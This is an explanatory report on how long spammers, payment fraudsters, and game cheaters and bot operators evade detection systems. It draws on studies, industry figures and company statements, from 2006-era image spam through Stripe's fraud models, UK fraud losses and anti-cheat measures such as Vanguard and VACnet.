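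According to Graham-Cumming, in January 2006 spammers began replacing single letters in words such as "Viagra" with tiny pictures of the letters. Within a couple of months, developers had announced add-ons for SpamAssassin that could read text in images. Spammers cut their pictures into random rectangles, which the mail program put back together on the screen, and drew lines across the text to confuse the reading software. They also changed a few pixels in every copy, because filters kept digital fingerprints of known spam images. Some tried very distorted lettering, but apparently gave it up because customers couldn't read it either.

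In August 2006, spammers began animating their images. An image would flash frames of random noise for a tenth of a second each, then show the advertisement for several minutes. A filter could find the advertisement by looking for the frame that stayed longest, so spammers spread the text over several transparent frames, none of them readable on its own. By the start of November, the SpamAssassin add-on could merge the frames and read the result. Each animation trick therefore had at most about three months before a filter could deal with it, and the later ones had less, though not every mail server will have installed the add-on at once.

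Graham-Cumming wrote in that November article that filters were coping with image spam. Image spam kept growing for another two months, perhaps because spammers sent more copies when fewer got through.

In June 2007, Redmond Channel Partner's *Image Attachments for Spam Decline* reported that IronPort's figure for image spam had fallen from 33% to 20% in two months. As late as May, Schneier's *Image Spam* (2007) had relayed an expectation that it would keep rising. IBM researchers later wrote that image spam had stopped almost completely by the summer, and according to ITBusiness.ca they measured close to zero in the second quarter of 2008. Image spam was still marginal in June 2005, so its rise and fall took about two years, with roughly a year and a half of heavy use.

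Better filters were one cause of the decline in image spam. An IronPort product manager told Redmond Channel Partner that filters were starting to react, and that other spam techniques had made up for the decline. Some spammers put their pictures on free hosting sites and sent only a link. Others moved the same picture into a PDF. iTnews' *Image spam drops again, but researchers see more PDF stock spam* describes PDF files from June 2007 with the same varied colours and fonts as earlier image spam. The PDFs advertised cheap shares whose price the senders hoped to push up. A picture suited that purpose well because the reader needed only the name of the share, not a link. If the family is defined as "text that the filter doesn't read", it includes PDF spam and therefore outlasted the attached image.

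Image spam came back several times. IBM measured it at 13.5% of spam in one week of October 2008 and 13% in one week of April 2009, though Threatpost, quoting IBM researchers at the time, gave 15–22% for late April. It returned in December 2013, when spammers sent each picture unchanged for an average of six days, although fingerprinting should have caught it easily. IBM's researchers weren't sure why, but suggested that the spammers expected filters to be unprepared after five years without large attacks.

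All of these shares come from companies that sold filters, and they differ greatly from the share in one independent archive. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, examined 5.1 million messages sent to decoy addresses and found image attachments in fewer than 5% of each year's messages. The difference may arise because the decoy addresses were on different mailing lists from the companies' customers. The timing of the rise and fall is therefore more trustworthy than the height of the peak.

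### When filter and spammer anticipate each other

In these episodes the filter reacts after the spammer has moved. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) instead studied a filter that plans for the spammer's next move, modelling spam as a game with costs on both sides.

The filter gains 1 point for every correct decision, loses 1 for every spam message it lets through, and loses c for every genuine message it blocks, where c is 10, 100 or 1,000. It should block a message only if the odds of spam exceed (1 + c)/2 to 1, so a higher c protects more genuine mail but lets more spam through. When c is 10, the threshold is 5.5 to 1, and the filter easily blocks the 200-to-1 message from the earlier example. When c is 1,000, the threshold is about 500 to 1, and the same message gets through without any padding.

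The spammer gains 20 points for each delivered message and loses 1 point for each added word. The best strategy is to add the fewest words that bring the odds below the limit, or to send the message unchanged if that would take more than 20 words. In the example, with a limit of 5.5 to 1, four words are enough, because 200 ÷ 3⁴ is about 2.5.

The filter then assumes that the spammer does exactly this. When it sees an innocent-looking message, it works out how likely spammers are to send it in that form:

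P(this message, given spam) = sum of P(original, given spam) over every original that the spammer would send in this form

A message that has just enough innocent words to slip under the limit becomes suspicious for that reason.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, with c set to 10. An ordinary Bayesian filter missed 94 of the undisguised spam messages. After the simulated spammer added words, it missed all 481. The filter designed to counter the spammer's changes missed 93 and blocked no genuine mail. Synonyms were harder to counter, and when the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding words, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the other filter missed 164.

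The anticipating filter had a large advantage because it was built with exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and methods, while the spammer assumed an ordinary filter. Designers who have only thought about added words can't build a real filter that anticipates a picture of text.

Dalvi and colleagues also simulated repeated rounds of the game, and the two sides never settled. The spammer padded messages with the words the filter rated most innocent, and the filter learned to stop rating them that way. When the spammer switched to other words, the first set disappeared from spam, and the filter rated those words innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels indefinitely. This happened even though they had proved that a simplified version of the game, in which each change to a message either carries a penalty of one unit or is ruled out, always has an equilibrium,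 where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

Something similar seems to have happened to SpamAssassin when developers removed old rules. Guerra and colleagues suggest running old and new filters together, so that the old filters can catch tricks the new ones no longer detect.

### Filtering nearly everything

*The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) reports that the large mail providers were close to perfect detection by 2019. Cisco, which had bought IronPort, advertised that its equipment caught over 99.9% of spam and wrongly flagged fewer than one message in a million. In 2023 Google said that Gmail stopped over 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. The companies calculate these rates themselves, and a provider can't easily count spam that neither its filter nor its users noticed. Ferrara adds that providers keep their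 methods secret, partly because spammers could learn from them.

Newer text models can recognize many disguised versions of a word at once. In 2023 Google gave Gmail's spam classifier a new component, RETVec, for turning text into numbers. RETVec works from the characters in a word instead of a fixed vocabulary, so "V1agra" gets numbers close to those for "Viagra" without anybody writing a rule for it. Google reported a 38% improvement in spam detection and 19% fewer false alarms. Gmail already stopped 99.9% of spam, which left no room for a 38% improvement overall, so the figure presumably describes the text classifier alone. In late 2024 Google said that a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware was blocking 20% more spam than before.

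Spammers use language models too. The security company Barracuda, working with researchers at Columbia University, estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam it detected in April 2025. The AI-written messages were more formal than human-written ones and contained fewer mistakes. Barracuda's filters had caught every message in the sample, so the estimate doesn't show whether AI helps spam get through. But a model can reword a pitch for each recipient at almost no cost, which makes repeated phrases and odd spellings less useful as evidence of spam. Filters have to rely more on things that rewording doesn't change, such as the link, the attachment and the computer that sent the message.

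Attackers adapt to those checks too. In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros, small programs inside Office documents that criminals had used to spread malicious software by email. In its 2024 threat report, IBM said attackers increasingly turned to malicious links during 2023.

Spammers keep trying even when filters catch nearly all spam, because sending a message costs almost nothing. If a filter improves from stopping 90% of spam to stopping 99.9%, the number of spam messages delivered out of every million sent falls from 100,000 to 1,000. To keep the same income, the spammer must send 100 times as many messages or earn 100 times as much from each one delivered.

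According to Brunton, spammers did some of both. Graham had thought they couldn't send more because they were already working at full capacity, but networks of hijacked computers made sending far cheaper. Spammers also moved from selling pills, at $5 or $10 a sale, to identity theft and malicious software, where a single success could bring in thousands. Gmail's figures are consistent with this. If the 15 billion messages it blocks each day are 99.9% of the total, about 15 million a day still arrive.

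A criminal can also send fewer, more convincing messages. Ferrara describes a 2006 study at Indiana University in which researchers sent phishing messages that imitated the university. In the study, 16% of recipients gave away their login details when the sender was a stranger, compared with 72% when the message seemed to come from a friend.

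## How long do fraudsters stay ahead of fraud detection?

Fraudsters who steal card or login details by phishing still have to turn them into money, and when they try, the bank's or shop's software checks the payment for fraud. Investigators may spot a new trick within hours, but a company that waits for customers' complaints before retraining its software can take about four months to respond. Once the software can detect a trick, fraudsters often look for a way around it, and in recent years many have persuaded account holders to send the money themselves.

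### How a card payment gets its score

Stripe, a company that processes online payments for shops, checks more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment. Michael Manapat, then a manager there, gave examples in his talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, including whether the buyer's internet address is in the country where the card was issued and how often banks declined the card in the past day. A model turns the characteristics into a risk score, and Stripe can block the payment if the score is above a limit. The whole process takes less than a tenth of a second, according to Stripe's *How we built it*.

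The limit for blocking a payment is hard to set because fraud is rare. About one payment in 1,000 on Stripe is fraudulent, and the company wrongly blocks 0.1% of the genuine ones. In a million payments, that means about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 genuine payments blocked, so even if Stripe caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be genuine. A lower limit would catch more new tricks, but shops would lose more sales.

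Payment companies therefore check again afterwards, when they have more time. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a second model looks for suspicious payments among those that went through. Investigators examine its alerts and block the card if they confirm a fraud. In this system's data, investigators had blocked only 1% of the affected cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. Thieves, meanwhile, tend to use a stolen card several times in quick succession.

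Blocking the card protects one customer, but the thief can repeat the trick with the next stolen card. To prevent that, the company has to update the system to recognise the trick.

### Why the system learns late

Engineers train fraud models on past payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes three sources of these labels for online sales at Microsoft. Chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and the shop has to return the money, are the slowest and can take weeks or months to reach the shop. Investigators' decisions arrive within minutes or hours, but not every company employs investigators. The system's own refusals are available immediately but least reliable, because nobody has checked them.

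*On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that investigators can check only a limited number of alerts. Some customers rarely read their card statements, so some frauds stay in the training data labelled as genuine payments.

Blocked payments create a different problem. Nobody disputes a charge that never went through, so the company can't tell whether it stopped a thief or turned away a customer. Manapat described how this misled Stripe's engineers. They trained a model on payments from 2013, and a second model trained the same way a year later was much worse. The first model had been blocking suspicious payments in the meantime, so the second had to learn from data in which much of the recognisable fraud was missing. People often blame such a drop on fraudsters adapting. Manapat said that fraudsters do adapt, but that this wasn't the reason for so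 large a change.

Manapat's solution is to let a few suspicious payments through on purpose. In his invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above the limit. The company lets a random 5% of those go ahead, which is 5,000 payments, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each one stands for 20 similar payments, so the system can stop about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the limit and went through, which gives:

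share of fraud caught = 80,000 ÷ (80,000 + 10,000) = 89%

The company also trains the next model on the 5,000 payments, counting each one 20 times. To keep the cost down, it can let through more payments that score near the limit, where the model is least certain, and almost none with the highest scores.

Suppose a gang discovers on 1 March that a shop's system rarely flags small orders of gift cards. The timeline below combines the delays that Nguyen and colleagues measured with the training schedule in Manapat's talk, so it doesn't describe any one company.

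| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The gang's first orders go through |
| 2 March | Investigators have blocked about 30% of the cards that the gang first used on 1 March |
| 8–11 March | They have blocked most of those cards, and the gang is using others |
| 31 March | The training data for the next model ends, with a month of the gang's orders in it |
| 30 April | The data for checking the new model ends |
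| 29 June | After a 60-day wait for disputes, engineers train and check the new model |

Training takes Stripe less than two hours, so faster computers would hardly shorten these four months, but getting labels sooner would. An analyst who notices the gift-card orders can write a rule against them the same day, and some systems update a model daily, using investigators' decisions as well as the older, more complete labels. But investigators mostly see payments that already looked suspicious, so a trick that raises no alerts isn't labeled as fraud until customers complain.

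### How fast a fixed model loses accuracy

*Concept drift* is a change over time in the relationship a model has learned, in this case between what a payment looks like and how likely it is to be fraudulent. If fraudulent gift-card orders rise from one in 1,000 to one in 20 after the gang arrives, a model trained on the earlier orders will score the later ones too low. Fraudsters also retry old tricks from time to time to see whether the system still catches them, according to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), much as spammers seem to have done.

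Published measurements of how quickly a fixed model loses accuracy disagree. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, used IEEE-CIS, a dataset of about 590,000 payments. Ozechi trained a detector on the earliest 60% and tested it, unchanged, on four consecutive blocks of 59,054 later payments. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) with recall (the share of frauds that the detector flags):

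F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The fixed detector's F1 score fell by about a quarter, from 0.27 in the first block to 0.20 in the last. Retrained detectors scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the fixed one, but their scores also fell. The best of them reached 0.22 in the last block, so retraining recovered only a small part of the loss.

However, this decline probably has little to do with fraudsters' tactics. The detector flagged unusual payments without using fraud labels. When Ozechi trained a second kind of model with labels on the same early payments, that model's accuracy did not fall significantly. A further test found no concept drift. The mix of payments did change, including the share of fraud, and F1 tends to fall when fraud becomes rarer, even if the detector is as good as before. The comparison with retraining is also unrealistic, because the best detector in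 the first block had been trained on payments from the third.

*Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) found almost no loss in risk-assessment data, although inspectors had reported that new strategies appeared from time to time. One model trained once on 10,000 cases and then faced five test sets of 2,500 cases each. In a second experiment, a new model trained on recent cases before each test. Both approaches averaged an F1 score of 0.87, with a slight decline for the fixed model in the last two tests. (Roughly half the cases belonged to each class, so this score isn't comparable with Ozechi's.)

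At Microsoft, by contrast, Mao and colleagues found that a fixed model did much worse on payments from outside its training period. They gave the model some inputs that change by themselves, such as:

recent fraud rate = fraudulent payments in the latest period ÷ all payments in that period

A model that takes the recent fraud rate for gift cards as an input can raise the score of every gift-card order when that rate goes up, without retraining. Models with such inputs did better than a fixed model built on the same data. But the inputs still depend on labels, so the measured fraud rate is too low until the chargebacks arrive.

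None of these studies isolates the effect of fraudsters changing their methods, so they don't show how long a new trick keeps working. Drift is also hard to detect early. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) reports that card fraud researchers mostly diagnose it after the system's error rate has risen. Measuring that rate also requires labels.

### Stripe's model for card testing

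Criminals often make small charges to find out which of their stolen cards still work. This is called *card testing*, and it is especially hard to label. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* explains that cardholders are less likely to notice and report a small charge. The card networks also provide no labels for card testing, so Stripe had to develop its own. Emily Sands, Stripe's head of information, said in American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* that criminals hide their tests at businesses with many payments, where a burst of attempts stands out less.

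In May 2025, Stripe announced a model trained on tens of billions of payments from its whole network. Its earlier models had reduced card testing by 80% over two years. Stripe said the new model had raised its detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64% "practically overnight". The rate rose from 59% to 97%, according to WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman*.

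According to WhiteSight, the older models each targeted a known trick, whereas the new one learned what normal payments look like. If that difference explains the improvement, Stripe blocked many related tricks at once instead of one at a time.

The 97% is Stripe's own figure and covers one kind of fraud at large merchants. It is hard to judge because the announcement gives no false-alarm rate, and a system can catch nearly every attack if it also blocks many legitimate payments. Both percentages also depend on Stripe's own labels, so they leave out any attack Stripe never recognised. "Overnight" describes the switch from one model to another. Attackers had already been using the weakness for some time, and Stripe doesn't say how long.

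### Features that are expensive to fake

Facebook's engineers already favoured features that are hard for attackers to change when they described the attack cycle in 2011. Xu, Goossen and colleagues report in *Deep Entity Classification* (2021) that attackers still adapted to some new detectors within hours.

Deep Entity Classification is a Facebook system that finds fake, hijacked, spamming and scamming accounts. It uses the characteristics of the people, groups, devices and internet addresses connected to an account, and of their connections in turn, rather than those of the account itself. A spammer can control how many friend requests they send, but they can't control how many their friends send or easily change the average age of their friends' accounts. The system calculates more than 20,000 such features per account. To limit the computation, it uses at most 50 neighbours for each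 feature. If there are more, it picks 50 at random each time it classifies the account.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on accounts that had got past earlier checks. At a setting where 95% of the accounts it flagged were abusive, it found half of the abusive accounts. A model based on each account's own behaviour couldn't reach that precision at any setting. In use, the system reduced the estimated share of abusive accounts on Facebook from 5.2% to 3.8%.

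At the time of the study, the system had been running for more than two years without any reports of attackers adapting to it. Earlier detectors had lasted only a few hours, so this suggests that features that are hard to fake last much longer. But the researchers measured the system's accuracy over only one month, during which it stayed stable. Facebook also retrained the model regularly, so the features weren't the only reason it lasted. And some attackers may have adapted without anyone noticing.

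The study also gives a reason to be cautious about early results like Stripe's. When a company tries a new detector on a small group of accounts, attackers lose little and have no reason to change their methods. Once the company uses it on all accounts, they adapt and its performance drops. Facebook sometimes waits to see what a suspicious account does before blocking it, which helps measure accuracy but lets some abuse continue.

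### From stolen cards to deceived customers

Fraud can decline for years after a gap closes. Some criminals copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a fake card. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, attributes the decline of this fraud since 2008 to chip cards. Losses fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and the copied cards now work mainly in countries that haven't yet upgraded to chips.

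Banks began to send customers a one-time passcode to confirm online payments. Criminals now trick customers into revealing the code, then use it to make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet. Frauds using stolen card details, mostly online, rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025, while the average loss fell from £300 to £132. The passcodes seem to have reduced the amount stolen in each fraud, but they haven't stopped thieves from trying.

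In *authorised push payment fraud*, the criminal persuades the account holder to send the money. The bank's software has much less evidence of fraud to work with, because the payment comes from the right person, usually on their own device and with the correct password. A warning can help if the customer is about to pay the wrong person. UK banks also use confirmation of payee, which checks whether the name on the receiving account matches the one the customer entered.

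These measures have probably contributed to a decline in scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else, such as a solicitor. Such scams caused over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 but just under a quarter in 2025. Meanwhile, losses from scams where the person the customer means to pay is a fraudster (fake investments, fake goods, invented romances and advance fees) rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Checking the payee's name doesn't help against a fake investment adviser whose account is in the right name. The totals don't show whether the same criminals switched from one kind of scam to the other.

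Criminals also use AI to imitate voices and faces. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the security companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe convincing impersonation scams and the use of *deepfakes* (realistic fake images or recordings) to open accounts. Fraudsters clone voices to deceive customers over the telephone, and they also feed fake selfies into identity checks to deceive the machine directly.

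The foreword gives no figures for losses from either, and both companies sell fraud detection. Cloned voices would help somebody impersonate a police officer, a bank employee or a company's chief executive, but losses from those scams fell in 2025. Losses from chief executive impersonation were only £5.6 million. Cloned voices may still have contributed to the growth in investment and romance scams, but the loss categories can't show whether they did.

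### Do rising losses mean that detection is failing?

Total UK losses rose by 4% in 2025, and authorised fraud accounts for the whole increase.

| Losses reported by UK Finance | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised: a criminal makes the payment | £783.8m | £744.2m | £703.4m |
| Authorised: the account holder makes it | £420.7m | £484.0m | £576.4m |
| Total | £1,204.6m | £1,228.2m | £1,279.8m |

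Total fraud losses in pounds are a poor measure of detection because they also depend on how much people spend and how often criminals try. Card fraud losses fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025. Banks stopped about 61% of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and 69% in 2025, judging by their figures for prevented and actual losses. Card fraud detection has therefore probably improved, though slowly. The figures for prevented fraud are less certain than those for losses because it is seldom clear whether a blocked payment was fraudulent.

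Open banking lets customers pay directly from their bank account through another company's app or website. Banks report that fraud in these payments is growing roughly in line with their use, according to Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026). This anecdotal evidence suggests that rising use could explain the growth in fraud, even if detection hasn't become worse.

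The picture is less encouraging for authorised fraud, where losses have grown by 37% since 2020. The 70p in every £1 that banks say they stop refers only to unauthorised fraud. Part of the recent growth may reflect better reporting, because victims have more reason to come forward now that UK payment firms must reimburse many of them. That requirement took effect on 7 October 2024, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025). UK Finance emphasises that 66% of authorised fraud cases begin online, but it wants technology companies to share the cost, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as one that banks can't solve alone.

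The feedback delay is also longer for these scams. A cardholder may notice a strange charge within weeks, but victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to recognise the fraud. UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, so some of the 2025 losses come from scams that began much earlier. A model trained on those cases may learn tactics that fraudsters have already abandoned.

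## How long do cheats and bots in online games avoid detection?

Game companies can ban cheaters quickly because they have a record of what every player did, and opponents can report suspected cheaters immediately. In 2024, the median cheater in the shooter Valorant completed only six games before being banned. But cheat programs often keep working after the accounts that used them are banned, and buyers can usually find a working one.

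Game companies look for two kinds of program. A *bot* plays in a person's place, usually in a role-playing game where thousands of players share one world. It repeats profitable tasks around the clock to collect game money and goods, which its owner sells for real money. A *cheat* helps a person who is playing. Common cheats in shooters are the *aimbot*, which aims the weapon, and the *wallhack*, which shows opponents through walls. Bots and cheats are useful only while they pass for ordinary human play, unlike programs that play openly as opponents.

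### Scanning the computer or studying the play

*Identify As A Human Does* (2024) distinguishes client-side from server-side detection. Client-side detection scans the player's computer for the code of known cheats and unusual behaviour by other programs. Since cheaters control that computer, they can alter the cheat's code or interfere with the scan. Many companies now run the scanner in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where ordinary programs can't easily tamper with it. Vanguard, Riot Games' scanner for Valorant, starts when the computer starts so that no cheat can load first and hide.

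Server-side detection looks for suspicious patterns in the record of play on the game company's servers. Hiding a program doesn't remove anything from that record, and cheaters have to outperform other players to gain anything, so some evidence of cheating reaches the server, though it may be weak. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that most aimbots now imitate the way a person aims instead of snapping instantly to the target. The more closely a cheat imitates a person, the more innocent players a detector will flag along with the cheaters.

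### Why companies delay bans

In a *ban wave*, a company that has learned to detect a cheat records who uses it and bans them all together days or weeks later. Phillip Koskinas, who works on Riot Games' anti-cheat software Vanguard, explained in early 2025 in *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record* that if the company blocks a cheat at once, its makers can try one change after another until it works again. Riot's */dev: Vanguard x LoL* describes the same policy of blocking a cheat immediately only where the block wouldn't reveal too much about how Vanguard detects cheats.

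Suppose a new cheat works for 10 days before the company can detect it. If the company bans its users at once, the maker quickly finds out what gave the cheat away and sells a new version three days later, which again works for 10 days. If the company waits 30 days before banning anyone, the cheat works for 40 days. By then the maker has released several updates and can't tell which change the company detected, or when. Say it now takes 60 days to produce a version that works. The share of the time that a working cheat is on sale is:

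days working ÷ (days working + days the detector holds)

With immediate bans, that is 10 ÷ 13 = 77%. With the wave, it is 40 ÷ 100 = 40%.

The wave lets cheaters spoil more games at first. If 1,000 cheaters each play five games a day, they spoil 200,000 games in the first 40 days with the wave, against 155,000 with immediate bans. The totals are equal on day 49, and after that the wave's total is lower. But the delay let the cheat work four times as long, so it is worthwhile only if the detector also keeps catching the cheat for at least four times as long, which here means 12 days instead of three. The calculation leaves out honest players who quit in the meantime.

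Neither Riot nor Blizzard, the maker of the shooter Overwatch, gives figures that would show whether real ban waves pass this test. In a forum post when Overwatch was five years old, Blizzard reported banning around a thousand accounts in an ordinary week and more than 10,000 in that day's wave. It keeps quiet about new detection methods to catch cheaters off guard, but part of the delay in banning is the time it takes to analyse well-hidden cheats. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, won't disclose when it bans cheaters, because the information could affect its security system.

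### How long accounts and cheats last

Riot also introduced Vanguard in League of Legends, a team strategy game. In */dev: Vanguard x LoL Retrospective* (2024), Koskinas, writing as mirageofpenguins, reported that cheaters could play fewer than 10 games before a ban, down from more than 45. He said most of the remaining delay was deliberate.

These counts measure how long an account lasts, but a banned cheater can return with a new account and the same program. Riot measures how long a program goes undetected by counting the days from the first use of a new or updated cheat until the company can detect it. It estimates the date of first use from the oldest account that a new detection method identifies. Koskinas called detection extremely fast at the time, but expected it to slow as cheats became more advanced.

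Cheat detection may soon fall behind when nobody updates it. Riot released no updates to Valorant over the 2024–25 holidays, and within weeks the share of ranked games with a cheater briefly reached 10% in Brazil. After staff returned, the share fell below 1% worldwide. The timing supports Koskinas's explanation that cheat makers took advantage of the pause, though Riot was also short-staffed.

Collins and colleagues studied 11 shooters and 80 websites that sold cheats, where a month's access to a cheat cost between about $10 and $240. To rate each game's protection, they wrote 14 small test programs that did the kinds of things cheats do, and recorded whether the game blocked each program or banned the account. They also followed the status pages where nine of the sites told customers whether each cheat was working. The table shows some of the results after 37 days, with the best-protected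 game at the top.

| Game | Where the scanner runs | Cheats followed | Average share of time working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 17 | 50% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 29 | 70% |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 25 | 77% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 15 | 72% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | Outside the kernel | 11 | 86% |
| Battlefield 1 | Almost no scanning | 3 | 98% |

Across the games, the strength of protection had a correlation of 0.95 with the average price of a cheat (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) and −0.77 with working time. Popularity had almost no relationship with price, so the higher prices probably reflect the extra work of getting past the scanner. With only 11 games, the exact correlations are uncertain. The sellers also wrote the status pages and had a reason to exaggerate. The researchers left out machine-learning detection on the game servers,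 so a cheat listed as working might still have got its users banned for the way they played.

The averages also don't show how easily a buyer could switch to another cheat. In every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat was available for the whole 37 days. Strong protection made individual cheats shorter-lived and more expensive, but it didn't end the supply.

Half of the cheats the study observed for The Finals stopped working within a day of a small update. A few days later, a larger update that included changes to the anti-cheat policy took five cheats offline for two to seven days. An update can break a cheat just by changing the game's code, so better detection did not cause all of this downtime.

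Companies also try to shut down the sellers. Activision's anti-cheat team says it has helped shut down 31 main suppliers of Call of Duty cheats, as Kicevski (2026) reports in *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Team Details Its Fight*. The revenue from cheats gives others a reason to replace them, although nobody knows how large it is. Collins and colleagues estimated that the 80 sites they studied, mostly in Europe and North America, earned between $12.8 million and $73.2 million a year. Activision cites an estimate of $3.5 billion for cheat subscriptions across 15 games. That estimate has a wider scope, but it comes from a company that sells threat intelligence.

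### Learned bot detectors after training

Bots are easier to recognise than cheats because repetition is what makes them profitable. In *You Are a Game Bot!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2016), researchers and the Korean company NCSOFT built a detector around this weakness for three role-playing games. It divides a week of play into five-minute periods and counts each type of action in each period. A score then shows how evenly the player's activity was spread over the different types. From the standard deviation of these scores, σ, the detector calculates:

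self-similarity = 1 − σ/2

A bot that does the same thing all week might have a σ of 0.02 and a self-similarity of 0.99, while a person who fights, trades and explores might have values of 0.3 and 0.85. The detector combines self-similarity with other measures, such as playing time. In tests on the three games, it scored a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human 94% to 99% of the time.

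A bot's owner can lower its self-similarity by varying what the bot does, but then it earns less. Like the features that Facebook's engineers preferred, self-similarity is hard to fake. The system also retrains itself when scores across the player population change abruptly. It led to bans for more than 15,000 bot users in about two years.

During that time a large group of bots appeared on a new server and played for less than 10 hours a week, compared with about 160 for the average bot. This was too little for the detector to recognise them. Lee and colleagues had thought such short sessions unprofitable. A month's subscription to the game Lineage cost $25, or about 6 million units of game money, and a bot earned at most 50,000 units an hour, so it needed 120 hours a month to break even. But game money on the new server sold for at least ten times the usual price, which cut the break-even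 point to 12 hours or less. The short-session bots became less common because the price fell and they stopped being profitable; the detector never learned to recognise them.

Kang and Kim, in *Quick and easy game bot detection based on action time interval estimation* (2023), tested how well a detector works up to about two months after training. They used 66 days of records from the role-playing game Aion, covering 1,466 bot accounts and 31,643 normal ones. Their detector measured how often and how regularly each player repeated the five actions that bots performed most, such as collecting items. They trained one version on the first day and ran it unchanged on the other 65 days, and trained another on the first week and ran it on the remaining 59. Neither version wrongly flagged any normal players.

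However, both versions missed many bots. In a test on data from the training day, the one-day version recognised only 17 of 34. A detector that flags only the most obvious bots can stay accurate for a long time. The bots' owners also had no reason to adapt, because the detector ran on stored records and didn't ban anyone. Kang and Kim expected that owners who understood the method would add random pauses. The two months therefore show how slowly bots change when nobody is using the detector against them.

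Detectors in use need more frequent retraining. *A Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (2025) describes one for Lineage W, where bots move through the game world in new ways every day. After each game update, the company has to retrain the detector within nine hours so monitoring can begin at 9 a.m. the next day.

Companies also accept many missed bots in order to avoid banning innocent players, who may sue. *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs* (2025) uses a large language model to check the detector's suspicions before a ban. Bans don't always have much effect anyway. In Lineage Classic, owners simply return with new accounts, and bots have caused login queues and taken over hunting grounds, according to Inven Global's *If it's frustrating, I'll clear it myself!*

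Scanning players' computers has sometimes worked better than using machine learning to detect cheats and bots. When Riot required League of Legends players to run Vanguard, its anti-cheat software, bots' playing time fell from more than a million hours a day to less than 5,000. Most bots ran on virtual machines that couldn't run Vanguard, so they couldn't connect to the game.

### Valve's classifier for aimbots

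Valve, the maker of Counter-Strike, began using a learned classifier called VACnet against aimbots in the late 2010s. According to PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* (2018), VACnet received the movement of the player's aim from half a second before each shot to a quarter of a second after, along with the weapon, the distance and the result. From 140 shots, it estimated how likely a jury of other players would be to convict the person of cheating. Suspicious cases went to such a jury, and its verdicts became new training data.

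Juries convicted in 80% to 95% of the cases VACnet submitted, compared with 15% to 30% of those players reported. Just after Valve retrained VACnet on a new cheat, the conviction rate briefly came close to 100%, until cheaters adapted. It was 99% for a while when Valve quietly extended the system to another game mode. McDonald (2018), a Valve programmer, said in the summary of a conference talk that VACnet picked up new cheating behaviour within hours and had reduced some types of cheat by a factor of one hundred.

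Jury verdicts arrive much faster than reports of disputed card payments, which helps explain why the delay is hours here and months in fraud detection. But "within hours" refers only to noticing the new behaviour, and Valve didn't say how long a cheat survived after that. The conviction rate doesn't count cheaters whom VACnet never submitted. McDonald admitted that subtle cheats remained difficult, and jurors can't teach the system to recognise cheats they miss themselves.

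### Cheats that read the screen

Some newer cheats leave less for a scanner to find because they use a vision model to locate opponents on the screen instead of reading the game's memory. In early 2025 Koskinas said simple versions of these were the favourite method in Brazil, where Vanguard had made memory-reading cheats less practical. He said Riot detected most of them quickly, but they still spread fast enough during the holiday break to contribute to the 10% peak.

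In 2024 Koskinas described cheats that read the screen as not very good, and cheaters' advantage in League of Legends had shrunk as more of them switched to this method. Better vision models may have made these cheats more effective since then. In June 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Internet Gaming Firms Move to Thwart AI-Distilled Cheating Ecosystems* reported that cheat makers were using small vision models distilled from larger ones, and that China's black market in games had passed 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion).

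In November 2026, the basketball game NBA 2K27 began permanently banning players for using vision-based cheats, with a new round of bans every 48 hours, according to Kicevski (2026, *NBA 2K27 Begins Banning Players for AI-Assisted Vision Cheats*). These cheats are therefore at least partly detectable, but the announcement doesn't include how long they had worked before the bans.

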